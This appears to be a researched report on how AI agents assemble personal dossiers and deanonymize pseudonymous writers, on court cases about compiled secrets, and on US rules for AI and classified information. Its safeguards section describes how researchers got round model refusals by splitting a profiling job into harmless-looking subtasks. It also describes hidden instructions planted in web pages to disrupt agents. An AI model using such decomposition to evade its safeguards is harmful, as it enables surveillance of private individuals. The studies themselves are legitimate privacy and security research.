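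In their example of a mosaic, a social media user posts a conference's acceptance email for a "first paper" and hides all the names. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform shows the post's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so a reader can look for a first author from that university and find the user's name.

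Mosaics and inferences from one text are both derived conclusions, since no input states them. However, only the mosaic could count under the American compilation clause, because a single item already reveals the fact in the blogger's case. The 60 people the team surveyed rated mosaics as more invasive than inferences from one text, but disagreed widely about whether looking into public information invades anyone's privacy at all.

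The team then built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation. A language model writes search queries and scores the short excerpts returned for relevance, novelty and likely value. The agent opens the promising pages, and the model adds, updates or deletes facts in a running profile. After each round, the model lists the gaps in the profile and any conclusions that follow from combining several sources. It uses both to plan the next searches.

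Chen and colleagues tried it on 30 consenting first authors of papers at a computer science conference. Human reviewers checked the facts.

| Investigator | Facts found per person | Share correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 |

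According to the paper's summary, the agent achieves over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3, but no single model in this test is shown to have done all of that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one that cost under $3, took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was quick and accurate, but it refused to investigate 30% of the people. The agent's profiles also contained more facts than the experts' profiles, but more errors too. A Gemini 2.5 Pro profile contained about seven false statements and a GPT-4.1 profile about 21, while the experts' much shorter profiles contained none.

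The same test supports the point that a model needs the records. Without web search, four of five models gave no correct facts about the volunteers, and the fifth got about 7% right. Almost everything the agent knew about them came from its searches rather than its training.

First authors are easy to profile because universities, publishers and conferences put so much about them online. The team therefore ran a second study with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found 67.8 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% of the facts about themselves. That was fewer facts than it found for the researchers, but still several times as many as the experts had found in the first test.

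To build one of these profiles, the agent followed a link from a volunteer's homepage to a hobby account with photos of food. The weekday posts came from cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, and the weekend posts came from another city. The agent concluded that the volunteer commuted weekly between the two, located the family home, and estimated the volunteer's income from the prices at the expensive restaurants in many of the photos. The volunteer confirmed all this and was shocked, because no single post revealed any of it.

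### Naming the people behind anonymous text

The agents above started with a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started instead with anonymous accounts and looked for the people behind them. In one test, they gave an agent descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, after removing names and direct identifiers. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. About 90% of the names it gave were right.

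A web search gives the researchers little control over what the agent sees, so they also built a method with four steps that they could test separately:

1. A language model reads everything an account has posted and extracts identifying details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns the details into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and finds the accounts with the most similar lists.
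3. A language model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it is in the match and discards weak ones.

Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of people with a true match whom the method matches correctly. An attacker can raise precision by proposing only the most likely matches, but this lowers recall, so the team reported recall at a fixed precision.

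The researchers compared their method with an adapted version of the best-known older attack, in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public profiles on the film site IMDb. The older attack needs data in neat columns, such as ratings, and does poorly on ordinary writing. In the main test, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the older attack found 0.1% of them and the new method found 45.1%. Using only the new method's first two steps and a similarity threshold found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model compare the candidates.

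Recall depended heavily on how much a person had written. Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films into two profiles each and tried to match them using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is aggregation in the Atomic Energy Commission's sense. They concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms, but their figures suggest that it still gives some protection to people who write very little.

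These tests also make the attacker's job easier than usual. Someone who links a Hacker News account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and may have posted more personal details than someone who is. In the main tests, every person had a match in the pool, whereas a real attacker often doesn't know whether there is one.

Lermen and colleagues did estimate what would happen if matches were rare. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match. Let *R* be the share of those that the method matches correctly and *W* the share that it matches wrongly. *F* is the share of accounts without a match for which it names someone anyway. Then:

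Precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

They reported that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That requires *F* to be about one in a million or lower. The claim may be right, but the test included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a small rate. Even if the method had raised no false alarms among them, *F* could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would make precision about 1.5%.

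Researchers have also tried such methods on people who had been promised some anonymity. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI system had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. The company had removed some identifying details. A month later, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link interviews with six of 24 scientists to specific scientific works. This revealed the authors' names, and in some cases only one author could have been the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the names correct.

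Success rates of about a quarter apply only to scientists who described work that could be looked up. The nine successes are 7% of all 125 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 from the same collection, but some of those only narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as one paper's coauthors. Nobody outside Anthropic can check any of these matches against a list of names. *AgentDoxx* therefore also created 822 artificial interviews from public information about known people, so that later tests could be checked against correct answers.

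### Which safeguards helped

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to be discreet. Qiao and colleagues tried three instructions: give only what the task needs, give only what suits the recipient and purpose, or follow privacy law and policy. When the model did not write out its reasoning, the instructions lowered the leak rate from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. When it did, the instruction to give only what the task needs lowered the leak rate from 81.4% to 69.8%, but the completion rate fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

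Training worked better than instructions. The team trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe and useful answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. On 500 new cases, the share of answers that gave the conclusion away fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, compared with 74.0% under the best of the three instructions. Task completion fell by only 1.4 percentage points, so the model had not simply learned to refuse. The team tested this training on only one model, with cases built in the same way as the training cases, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

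Refusal is a poor defence against deliberate investigation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request made through its own research tool, but only 3.3% of the time when it was part of the team's agent. The agent gives the model small tasks that each look harmless, such as scoring an excerpt or updating a list, and never requests a dossier outright. The team then added a standing instruction to refuse tasks that affect privacy. It blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and 6.9% of attempts in the other. Li also got past safeguards by dividing the work into steps that looked innocent. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can detect such attacks, because ordinary users routinely use models to summarise, search and rank.

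People have had little success in confusing the agents. Chen and colleagues placed hidden instructions and false data in personal pages, which disrupted the agent in at most 0.23% of attempts. Paleka and colleagues tried decoys with one volunteer. According to 爱范儿, they thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and adjusted internship dates on LinkedIn. The finished dossier included a note that the person was deliberately obscuring information about themselves. Checking on the girlfriend used about 5% more of the budget.

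Removing information at the source is more promising, though harder. Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers strip hidden data from files. Of 49 PDFs that their agent collected, 15 exposed the author and the software used, and seven of 49 images contained camera data, sometimes including the location. The team also helped volunteers ask websites to delete pages, and some of the originals and their copies disappeared. But universities, employers and friends publish much of what the agents find, so a person can't control it the way a navy can control a tug booking. Copies may also survive in web archives after the original page is gone.

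### What this means for military and company secrets

There is little public evidence on how well AI systems assemble military or corporate secrets. Proprietary and confidential information is one of TOP-Bench's five subject areas. Leak rates were above 86% in all five, but the cases are invented. Any government that has run such a test on real records would have good reason to classify the results.

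The dossier studies probably overstate what an outsider could learn about a naval unit. Researchers and people who volunteer for privacy studies often have long public records under their own names, while a unit's fuel orders and leave notices are kept on an internal network. But the unit's sailors are private individuals with phones and families, and at $100 each, dossiers on a crew of 200 would cost $20,000. None of the studies tested whether dossiers on a group of people can reveal what the group is about to do.

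An outsider would also have trouble knowing which conclusions to trust. In these studies, the volunteers or the researchers could sort the true statements from the false ones. A foreign navy that deduces a sailing date can't ask anyone whether it's right, and an average accuracy of 90% may not apply to the one statement it cares about. When Chen and colleagues' agent used GPT-4.1, its accuracy on their 30 researchers ranged from 21% to 100%, depending on the kind of fact.

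TOP-Bench is the closer comparison for an assistant inside the navy's own network, because that assistant already has access to the records. The navy could adapt the method to test its own assistant. It would take a fact from a classification guide, such as the date of a past deployment, and collect the unclassified records from the weeks before the deployment. It would then give the assistant routine tasks that use those records and count how often the date appears in the answers. Because the navy would start from a known secret, it would not have to check every possible combination of records.

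## When have courts accepted that harmless pieces add up to a secret?

American courts have mostly considered the mosaic theory in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act. If an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue, and the agency must release the records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government won five of the seven leading cases between 1972 and 1987, although the judges often had other reasons for ruling in its favour.

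### A reason for judges to defer

The earliest of these cases, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), was about a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee who had promised in writing to keep the agency's secrets. When he began to write about the agency after leaving, the government got a federal court order requiring him to submit his work to the CIA before publishing it. An appeals court largely upheld the order. It ruled that the CIA could stop him from publishing classified information he had learned in his job, unless it was already public, but could not stop him from publishing unclassified information.

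The court brought up combined information to explain why judges should not check whether the CIA had classified each item correctly. In a passage that *Classification of Compilations of Information* reprints, the court wrote that an item that "may seem trivial to the uninformed" could matter a great deal to someone with a broader view. This was a general reason to trust the agency, and later courts have used the passage in the same way. The ruling did not depend on any particular set of harmless facts in Marchetti's drafts.

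The comparison with a mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War sued over surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) and wanted the government to say whether it had intercepted their international messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. It argued that even a yes or no would help foreign intelligence services, and the appeals court agreed.

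The harmless piece in that case was a "yes" or "no" about whether the NSA had intercepted one person's messages. If a protester had sent all their messages abroad through one cable company, a "yes" would show that the NSA was reading that company's traffic. A few dozen such answers could show which routes were safe to use.

### Lists of titles

The government lost a case over the Defense Department's lists of research titles, which Arvin Quist later used as an example of bad classification. The department published an index called the Technical Abstract Bulletin, and a requester named Florence sued for the indexes to the 19 July 1974 issue. Most of the reports listed were unclassified, and the department had reworded the titles of the others so that every title was unclassified. But it had classified the index as a whole as Confidential, so it claimed Exemption 1.

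In *Florence v. United States Department of Defense* (1976), Judge June Green ruled that the department had to release every unclassified entry in the index. She relied on the part of the act that requires an agency to release any "reasonably segregable portion" of a record after removing the exempt parts, and she found that each unclassified entry was such a portion. She did not decide whether the department had classified the index properly. According to Quist, the department then released the whole document as unclassified.

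Green's opinion is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't address the department's main concern, that releasing every title could reveal the direction of secret research when the titles are read together. Her approach works well when the sensitive part of a record is a sentence that someone can cross out, but it doesn't protect information that comes from the relationship between sentences.

In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), another judge of the same court accepted that relationship as a reason to withhold records. Morton Halperin, a former member of the council's staff, had asked for lists of the titles of its policy memoranda. The government argued that the lists could reveal more than the separate titles did, for example by showing the order in which the council took up subjects. Suppose the council commissioned a study of a country's ports, then one of its oil imports,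 and made a decision about that country a week later. A reader could guess that the council had considered a blockade, even if no title used the word.

### The ratings of 168 Army units

The fullest dispute over a compilation began when Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, asked the Army for its readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. Each unit had four ratings, covering resources such as personnel and equipment, for a total of 672. Under an Army regulation at the time, the ratings of a single unit were explicitly unclassified.

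The Army refused. It claimed that the regulation referred only to the raw data behind the ratings, so the ratings themselves were classified. It also argued that, even if each unit's ratings were unclassified, the full set had the "added factor" that the Defense Department's rules required for classifying a compilation. The Army said that anyone who had all the ratings could work out its combat potential.

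The trial court rejected both arguments and ordered the Army to release the ratings. It pointed out that 168 people could each request the ratings of one unit and then pool the answers. The Army replied in a sworn written statement that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and would have refused to provide the ratings.

That reply creates a problem for the Army. If the first person was entitled to one unit's ratings because they were unclassified, so was the fiftieth. The Army could refuse the fiftieth only by treating those ratings as classified because of what the other 49 people had received. It would have had to track every release and decide where to stop, the same problem as in the missile silo puzzle.

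The appeals court reversed the decision in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). Three generals had sworn that the Army had always considered the ratings classified under a regulation about 18 years old, and courts normally give great weight to an agency's reading of its own rules. The court gave the generals' statements "utmost deference". It also accepted the "added factor", relying on the statements of two generals, and did not accept the trial court's point about separate requests. The Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) summarised the ruling for other agencies as allowing them to withhold a sensitive compilation even if its parts were not necessarily classified.

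Immediately after the Army first refused Taylor's request, it began classifying even a single unit's ratings as Confidential. It could then refuse similar requests without arguing that the ratings became secret when compiled. The Defense Department also asked for the 1982 executive order to include "vulnerabilities or capabilities" among the subjects officials could classify, partly to give them a firmer basis for protecting readiness information.

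Quist thought the rule change might have influenced the appeals court. He believed the decision rested mostly on the generals' evidence that the ratings had always been classified, so it did not contradict his rule about compilations. *Taylor* is still good authority for an agency that wants to protect a compilation, but the Army's conduct suggests it should have protected the individual ratings.

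### The Supreme Court and the CIA's researchers

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), two people requested the names of the universities and scientists involved in MKULTRA, a secret CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The CIA released the names of the institutions that agreed to be identified, but withheld the names of 21 others and all the individual researchers. It relied on Exemption 3 and a 1947 law that made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods".

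The Supreme Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources. The universities were a harder question because a university's name does not identify anyone who worked there. The government argued that a foreign intelligence service could combine the name with other details to identify the researchers. The Court agreed and allowed the CIA to withhold the universities' names as well. The government's argument is more plausible for a small university with two specialists in the relevant drug than for a large one with a medical school.

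*Sims* is the highest authority for the mosaic argument, but it helps the navy less than it helped the CIA. The CIA could rely on a statute about sources, so it did not have to show that each name met the executive order's test for classification. The navy would have to meet that test to protect a sailing date under Exemption 1.

### The bulletins return

The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, later asked for the same Technical Abstract Bulletins that Green had ordered the department to release. The department refused and won in the trial court. Circuit Judge Becker (1987), in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, accepted that individually harmless entries could together justify withholding, but sent the case back because the facts were unclear. The Committee had not disputed the compilation theory itself, so the court heard no argument against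 it.

The department argued that a reader of all the entries could see where American weapons research was heading, and that a project's disappearance from the bulletins would be a further clue. The Quakers answered that nobody could tell whether a project had disappeared because it had failed or because it had succeeded and become Top Secret. Becker thought it was enough for a hostile country to know that one of the two was true, since it could then direct its spies to the projects most likely to matter. How much that would help depends on how many of the missing projects had succeeded. If 19 out of 20 had failed, most of the spying would be wasted.

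The Quakers also made the argument that had succeeded in *Florence*, that the department must release every unclassified entry. Becker replied that this ignored the compilation theory, which an agency needs only when the individual entries are unclassified. He then distinguished several ways a collection can reveal more than its parts, because they call for different remedies. If the order of the reports reveals the secret, the department can remove the dates. If related entries reveal too much when read together, removing the summaries might be enough.

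The risk from sheer quantity was harder to judge. Becker compared the entries to a jigsaw puzzle whose picture a person can guess before all the pieces are in place. In principle, the department should release as many entries as it could without making the picture "guessable". He was reluctant to choose that number and left it to the department's expertise.

The court could not tell how much an entry revealed. The Quakers' expert, David Johnson, had read four of the 26 issues from 1983 and said that "very few" reports had summaries. The department's expert, Paul Robey, found summaries for 9,083 (74%) of the 12,334 entries for that year in a computer file. But Robey's agency had not kept copies of the issues, so he could not say whether the printed entries matched the file. Becker estimated in his opinion that Johnson had read about 475 entries, but that is the average for one issue, and four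 would contain about 1,900. If Robey's percentage applied to the printed issues, Johnson should have seen about 1,400 summaries, far more than "very few".

Johnson had also said that many of the entries appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries. Becker asked the trial court to look into this too, but acknowledged that the bulletins might still reveal something through their arrangement. Judge Garth dissented. He thought the number of summaries no longer mattered once the court had accepted that titles alone could reveal sensitive information.

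By the time the trial court reconsidered the case, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The Quakers argued that the department could remove the same information from the old issues and release the rest. According to Quist, the trial court refused.

### A prosecution over phone books

In Norway, prosecutors used the same reasoning against people who had collected the pieces themselves. Ivar Johansen, a peace activist, had located several military intelligence stations using sources such as the phone book and a union journal that printed the number of votes cast in each local section. Prosecutors charged him and several others with breaching national security law. The defence lawyers asked Nils Petter Gleditsch and Owen Wilkes, two researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, to testify.

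Gleditsch described what followed in an interview with the historian Hilde Henriksen Waage, in *A Social Democratic Peace*. He and Wilkes repeated the work more thoroughly to show that Johansen's information could not be secret. They worked backwards through old phone directories to find when each station had first appeared. Union records helped them locate the stations. Wilkes explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies* (1981) that 50 union members in a remote fishing village meant another spy station. They also compared the antennas they could see from public places with those in military handbooks to work out what the stations did. They concluded that the United States paid for the stations, and suggested that one listened to the radio traffic of foreign embassies in Norway.

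They released their report just before Gleditsch testified, and the authorities prosecuted them for it. The government relied on what Norwegians called the "pieces of the puzzle" principle, under which combined information could be secret even if every piece was public. Prosecutors had used the principle against Soviet spies in 1954 and 1968, and the Supreme Court had upheld both convictions.

The Oslo City Court tried Gleditsch and Wilkes in May 1981 and gave them six-month suspended sentences. They also had to pay a fine, according to Gleditsch's *Surveillance Under Control?* (2015). The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1982, though two of its five judges would have sent the men to prison. The Press' *Call to stop trial of Owen Wilkes* (1981) reported that nobody was allowed to name the stations at the trial, although anyone could find them in a published report.

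The verdict doesn't settle whether phone books and journals alone would have been enough to convict Gleditsch and Wilkes, because they had also photographed and sketched antennas at places where signs warned that a 1914 law on military secrets applied. Gleditsch admitted that he had never bothered to read that law, and thought that breaking it had strengthened the prosecution's case.

### The trouble with disproving a mosaic

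The American cases gave agencies an argument they could apply to almost any record. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, called the theory "essentially valid", but argued that agencies and courts had applied it in "unfalsifiable" ways that invited abuse and overbroad secrecy. The lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also accepted that the mosaic effect is real, but pointed out that officials usually offer the theory as an argument.

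The argument is hard to disprove because it depends on what an adversary already has. An agency says that a record would help an adversary who holds certain other pieces, but it might not say which pieces, or even know. The person requesting the record cannot show that the adversary lacks them. If the agency wins, nobody finds out whether releasing the record would have done any harm, and if it loses and nothing bad happens, it can say that the adversary still lacks the last piece.

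Pozen also thought this use of the theory conflicted with the text and purpose of the Freedom of Information Act. Under the act, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and judges must decide for themselves whether it does, inspecting the disputed records in private if they choose. A court that accepts a general warning about mosaics comes close to making the requester prove that a record is safe to release. Pozen therefore wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely, which he acknowledged was contrary to precedent.

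He wrote after agencies had begun to use the theory more aggressively in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government had closed the deportation hearings of people it considered of special interest to its terrorism investigation, arguing that small details from the hearings could help terrorist groups work out what investigators knew. Newspapers sued for access under the First Amendment. In 2002 an appeals court ruled against the blanket closure in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, partly because it could see no limit to the government's argument. Weeks later another appeals court allowed the closures in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, in an opinion by Becker, who had written about the jigsaw puzzle 15 years before.

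The government's reply to critics is that judges cannot see the other pieces an adversary holds. In *Van Z. Krikorian v. Department of State* (1993), the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier statement that judges "lack the expertise necessary to second-guess such agency opinions" in a typical national security case. An agency may know from its own spying what a foreign service has collected, but explaining this in open court would reveal another secret.

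This is a good reason to defer to an agency about what an adversary knows and how much damage a disclosure would do, but a much weaker reason to defer about whether a conclusion follows from the records or whether the records are already public. A judge can follow an inference once someone has written it down, and can ask what is in a library catalogue. If the explanation is itself sensitive, the agency can give it to the judge in private. Such scrutiny can be limited. In his opinion on the bulletins, Becker deferred to the department on the damage but still wanted to know what the entries contained and who could already read them.

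### What the navy would have to show

Suppose a reporter requests the AI assistant's summary of the naval unit's paperwork before the ship sails. To use Exemption 1, the navy must have classified the summary properly. It should then tell the court which fact the summary adds to its sources. A judge can look for "the unit deploys on 12 March" in the records, but "patterns of naval activity" is too vague to check.

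The navy should also explain, step by step, how the date follows from the three sets of records. This helps to decide how much of the summary it can release. Deleting the final sentence would not hide the date if the paragraphs about fuel, leave and the tug remained. On Green's approach, the navy would have to release those paragraphs if each was unclassified. Becker's approach would let it withhold them. But once the navy has explained that the exact day comes from the tug booking, a judge could reasonably ask why it can't remove that paragraph and release the others.

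Finally, the navy should show that the date is not already public by checking the port's published schedule, local newspapers and its own press office's statements. If a newspaper has guessed the date, the navy would instead have to argue that disclosure would confirm the guess, a separate claim that needs its own explanation.

A model that actually derives the date could be good evidence, because it would replace a general's opinion with a demonstration. Suppose the reporter has asked for the tug booking as well. The navy could give a model the records that it thinks an adversary has, ask when the unit will leave, and repeat the test with the booking added. The value of the booking to the adversary is then roughly:

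Uplift = share of correct answers with the booking − share of correct answers without it

If the model gives 12 March in 8 of 100 runs without the booking and 63 of 100 with it, the booking helps an adversary work out the date. If the figures are 61 and 63, the adversary can probably work it out anyway, and withholding the booking would achieve little. The navy's claim could therefore fail the test, which answers part of Pozen's objection.

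The result would depend heavily on how the navy set up the test. Giving the model only the three relevant records out of 400 would do the hardest part of the work for it. The question should not mention a deployment, and the model should not be able to find the answer through a web search. The court would also want results from several models, since 100 runs of one model mostly show how that model behaves. Even a fair test would start from the navy's guess about what the adversary has. A correct answer would show that someone can derive the date, but not that disclosing it would cause damage. A wrong answer would not prove that the booking was safe to release, because a foreign analyst may know things about the unit that the model does not.

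The reporter could also run a test. If a model found the date using only public sources, the navy would struggle to argue that the booking revealed anything new. The reporter should probably give the result to the judge under seal rather than publish it, because Gleditsch and Wilkes published their demonstration that anyone could find Norway's intelligence stations, and it became the evidence against them.

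## What do official rules say about AI outputs?

A judge considers what a record reveals only after someone has asked for it and an agency has refused, but the staff officer has to consider what the naval summary reveals before sending it to a colleague. The main American guidance on government secrets and AI is Notice 2026-01, which ISOO (2026) issued on 30 March 2026. It covers classified information and CUI, and nearly all of it concerns what staff put into an AI system.

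### What staff may put in

Under the notice, staff may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to an environment not accredited for such information. Accreditation is formal approval for a system to hold information of a given sensitivity. The wording does not make fully clear whether an internet connection alone rules a system out, but "otherwise" suggests that it does so only if the connection lacks accreditation. The Pentagon's own AI platform fits that reading, since it searches the web and accepts CUI.

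ISOO also wants agencies to update their policies on both kinds of information, and to consult their technology, security and classification staff before allowing either on an AI system. To help with those discussions, it describes several types of system. An open system takes in new information and may change its behaviour as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system works only from the data it had when its developers built or deployed it, and stays the same until they change it. A one-way system takes in outside information, such as web pages, but keeps what the user types within the session or another boundary.

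These categories help an official judge where a user's information might go, but they are less useful for judging what an answer might reveal. ISOO describes a closed system's output as largely knowable in advance. That is true of a simple rule-based program, but not of a language model that receives new records every morning, even if the model itself doesn't change. A one-way system could even make compilation easier, because it can combine the navy's fuel orders with the port's public schedule. The officer's documents would stay inside the boundary, but the officer would still receive a conclusion that neither source supported alone.

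ISOO defines generative AI as producing "new, original content", but its notice contains no instructions for marking that content and does not mention compilations or derived conclusions. Agencies must still follow Executive Order 13526, so its compilation clause applies to an AI summary as it does to any other document. But an officer would have to know about the clause already, because ISOO cites neither the clause nor its own 2017 notice on compilations.

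### GenAI.mil

The staff officer would probably use GenAI.mil, which the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War) launched in December 2025. The platform began with a version of Google's Gemini and now also offers versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department has certified the tools for CUI and for Impact Level 5, a security grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Edwards (2026) reported in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* that in June 2026 the Navy made the platform its standard service for using generative AI with CUI.

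The Marine Corps, part of the Department of the Navy, has published detailed rules for users. Its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), MARADMIN 018/26, opened the platform to all Marines, civilian staff and contractors on government equipment. They could enter CUI, but not personal, health or classified information. They could also upload files and ask questions about them, search the web, and return to old conversations, which the platform saves.

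The ban on personal information was later relaxed. As of 29 November 2026, the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guidance page for Marines, allows them to enter 36 categories of personal data, including names, ranks, home addresses and military records, but not health records or classified information. A clerk who would have had to remove the names from the leave notices in January can now upload the notices unchanged. Marines should enter only the personal data a task needs, but this rule applies to each upload separately and doesn't limit what several uploads reveal together.

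The message makes users accountable for "any products derived from the system" and requires them to verify the system's answers before official use. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that users become responsible for an output once they accept it, and that they must label documents written with AI. That label does not show how sensitive the document is. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, described similar rules on accountability and labelling in the Pentagon's 2023 interim guidance.

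Verifying the naval summary could make it more sensitive. The assistant's sailing date of 12 March is only a well-founded guess until an officer follows the rule and calls the operations staff to check it. If they say it is right, the officer has a confirmed sailing date in an unmarked document.

Making users responsible for the output they accept also doesn't clearly cover the output they reject. Suppose the officer deletes the date before sending the summary on. The officer hasn't accepted that sentence, but it remains in the chat history. A typical chat program sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new question. If an official had meanwhile decided that the date was Secret, the officer's next question would put classified information into a system that isn't approved for it. The ban on classified inputs therefore works only if somebody has marked the earlier outputs correctly.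 When Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's acting chief information officer, warned in 2023 about what language models save, her concern was users' prompts, according to Federal News Network.

The Marine Corps message lists agents and connections to the Corps' own data among the platform's planned features. Versions for classified networks are also coming, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. A Secret network could properly hold a new conclusion that turned out to be Secret. But several Secret items can combine into something Top Secret, which that network could not properly hold.

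### The missing classification guide

The Pentagon set out to write guidance on this. In August 2023 it created Task Force Lima within its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and gave it 18 months to work out how the military should use generative AI. In February 2024 the task force's commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, announced that it was writing a classification guide for large language models. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* quotes him as saying he could not claim "mission complete" without it.

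Someone asked Lugo whether a model could assemble classified information from unclassified data, a question he had already heard roughly five times that day. He would not officially call it a problem yet, but he was fairly confident that it could happen, since it had happened before generative AI. In his example, which is similar to the naval case, someone combines several details about operations and learns "where a particular unit is going to be, and when". He thought language models made this harder to manage because they work quickly, have access to so much information, and reach conclusions that nobody can be sure are true. His team was also helping an interagency group write guidelines for the rest of the government.

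The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (December 2024) recommends closing the task force and mentions no finished guide. It also recommends further research on "classification by aggregation", so the office still regarded the question as unsolved ten months after Lugo's announcement.

The guide may exist but not be public. The Department of Defense manual that took effect the next month does not allow public release of even unclassified classification guides, partly because their contents could reveal critical information when combined. But a guide helps only if users know about it, and neither ISOO's notice nor the Marine Corps' rules direct users to one for language models.

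The Chief of Naval Operations' 2008 reminder to consider compilations reached only the people who write classification guides, on subjects from undersea warfare to deception. The Federation of American Scientists warned that classification by compilation "lends itself to misuse" because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification. Pentagon officials must review each guide at least every five years, but an AI assistant can at any time produce a combination that nobody has considered.

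### The marking gap

Because the naval records are all unclassified, the staff officer can mark the summary Secret only if a classification guide calls for it. But the guide may list only submarine deployments, and this unit has none. The summary then goes out as unclassified even though nobody has decided the date is harmless.

Only an official with original classification authority can make that decision. The Pentagon gives this authority to as few senior officials as possible, but the procedure is reasonably practical. The official checks whether someone has already classified the combination, then makes the decision and records it in the guide. If time is short, the official can issue a memorandum first and update the guide within a year.

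The question may not reach the official. The manual's instructions on intelligence require a user who cannot find guidance, or is unsure how to apply it, to refer the product to the office that manages classification. That duty, like the similar one in the executive order, depends on the user having a doubt. An analyst who works out a sailing date by hand knows they have inferred it, but the staff officer who reads the date at the end of a routine summary, below three paragraphs that repeat unclassified records, may not notice that it is new.

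If one summary in 500 contained a sensitive new conclusion, an officer who read ten a day would see one about every ten weeks, probably too rarely to stay alert. Referring every summary would not work either. If 40 officers did that, the officials would receive 400 summaries a day and find, on average, fewer than one that mattered.

The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025), a memorandum from its chief information officer, requires any office that combines data to assess what the combination could reveal. The office must also notify the appropriate original classification authority that a new or updated classification guide may be needed. The rule applies on occasions such as joining two data products or building a new system. If reviewers disagree about how sensitive the result is, they take the dispute to a higher board. The office then agrees on protections with the managers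 of the data and reassesses them every year.

If the navy had such a rule, the office that connected the assistant to the fuel, leave and harbour records would have to consider the combination before anyone asked a question. An official could then add deployment dates to the guide. This is much better than relying on the staff officer to notice a sentence, but it wouldn't catch everything, because the reviewers examine the data's structure and planned uses, while the assistant's conclusions depend on that week's records. The owner of an approved system can also comply by certifying once a year that its general security review covered the same points. The framework extends to "any other actions where the aggregation of data may be a concern", which could include a single AI answer if someone first recognised it as a concern.

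### Checks before publication

Federal agencies must consider the mosaic effect before publishing a dataset. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, adopted this rule in its 2013 open data policy, M-13-13. In the last days of the Biden administration, OMB replaced that policy with *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), or M-25-05. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) confirmed that M-25-05 remained in effect after the change of president. Officials still use the check, and Hannemann (2026) included it in *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire*, a presentation on publishing wildfire data.

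An agency first decides whether the law allows it to release the data. It then assesses the risks, including what someone could learn by combining the data with other available information. For personal data and possible security concerns, it has to consider public information "in any medium and from any source". The agency must publish unless the risks outweigh the public interest. If only part of a dataset is risky, it should remove that part and consider releasing the rest. Before each new release, it must reassess whether people could be identified, because that risk changes over time.

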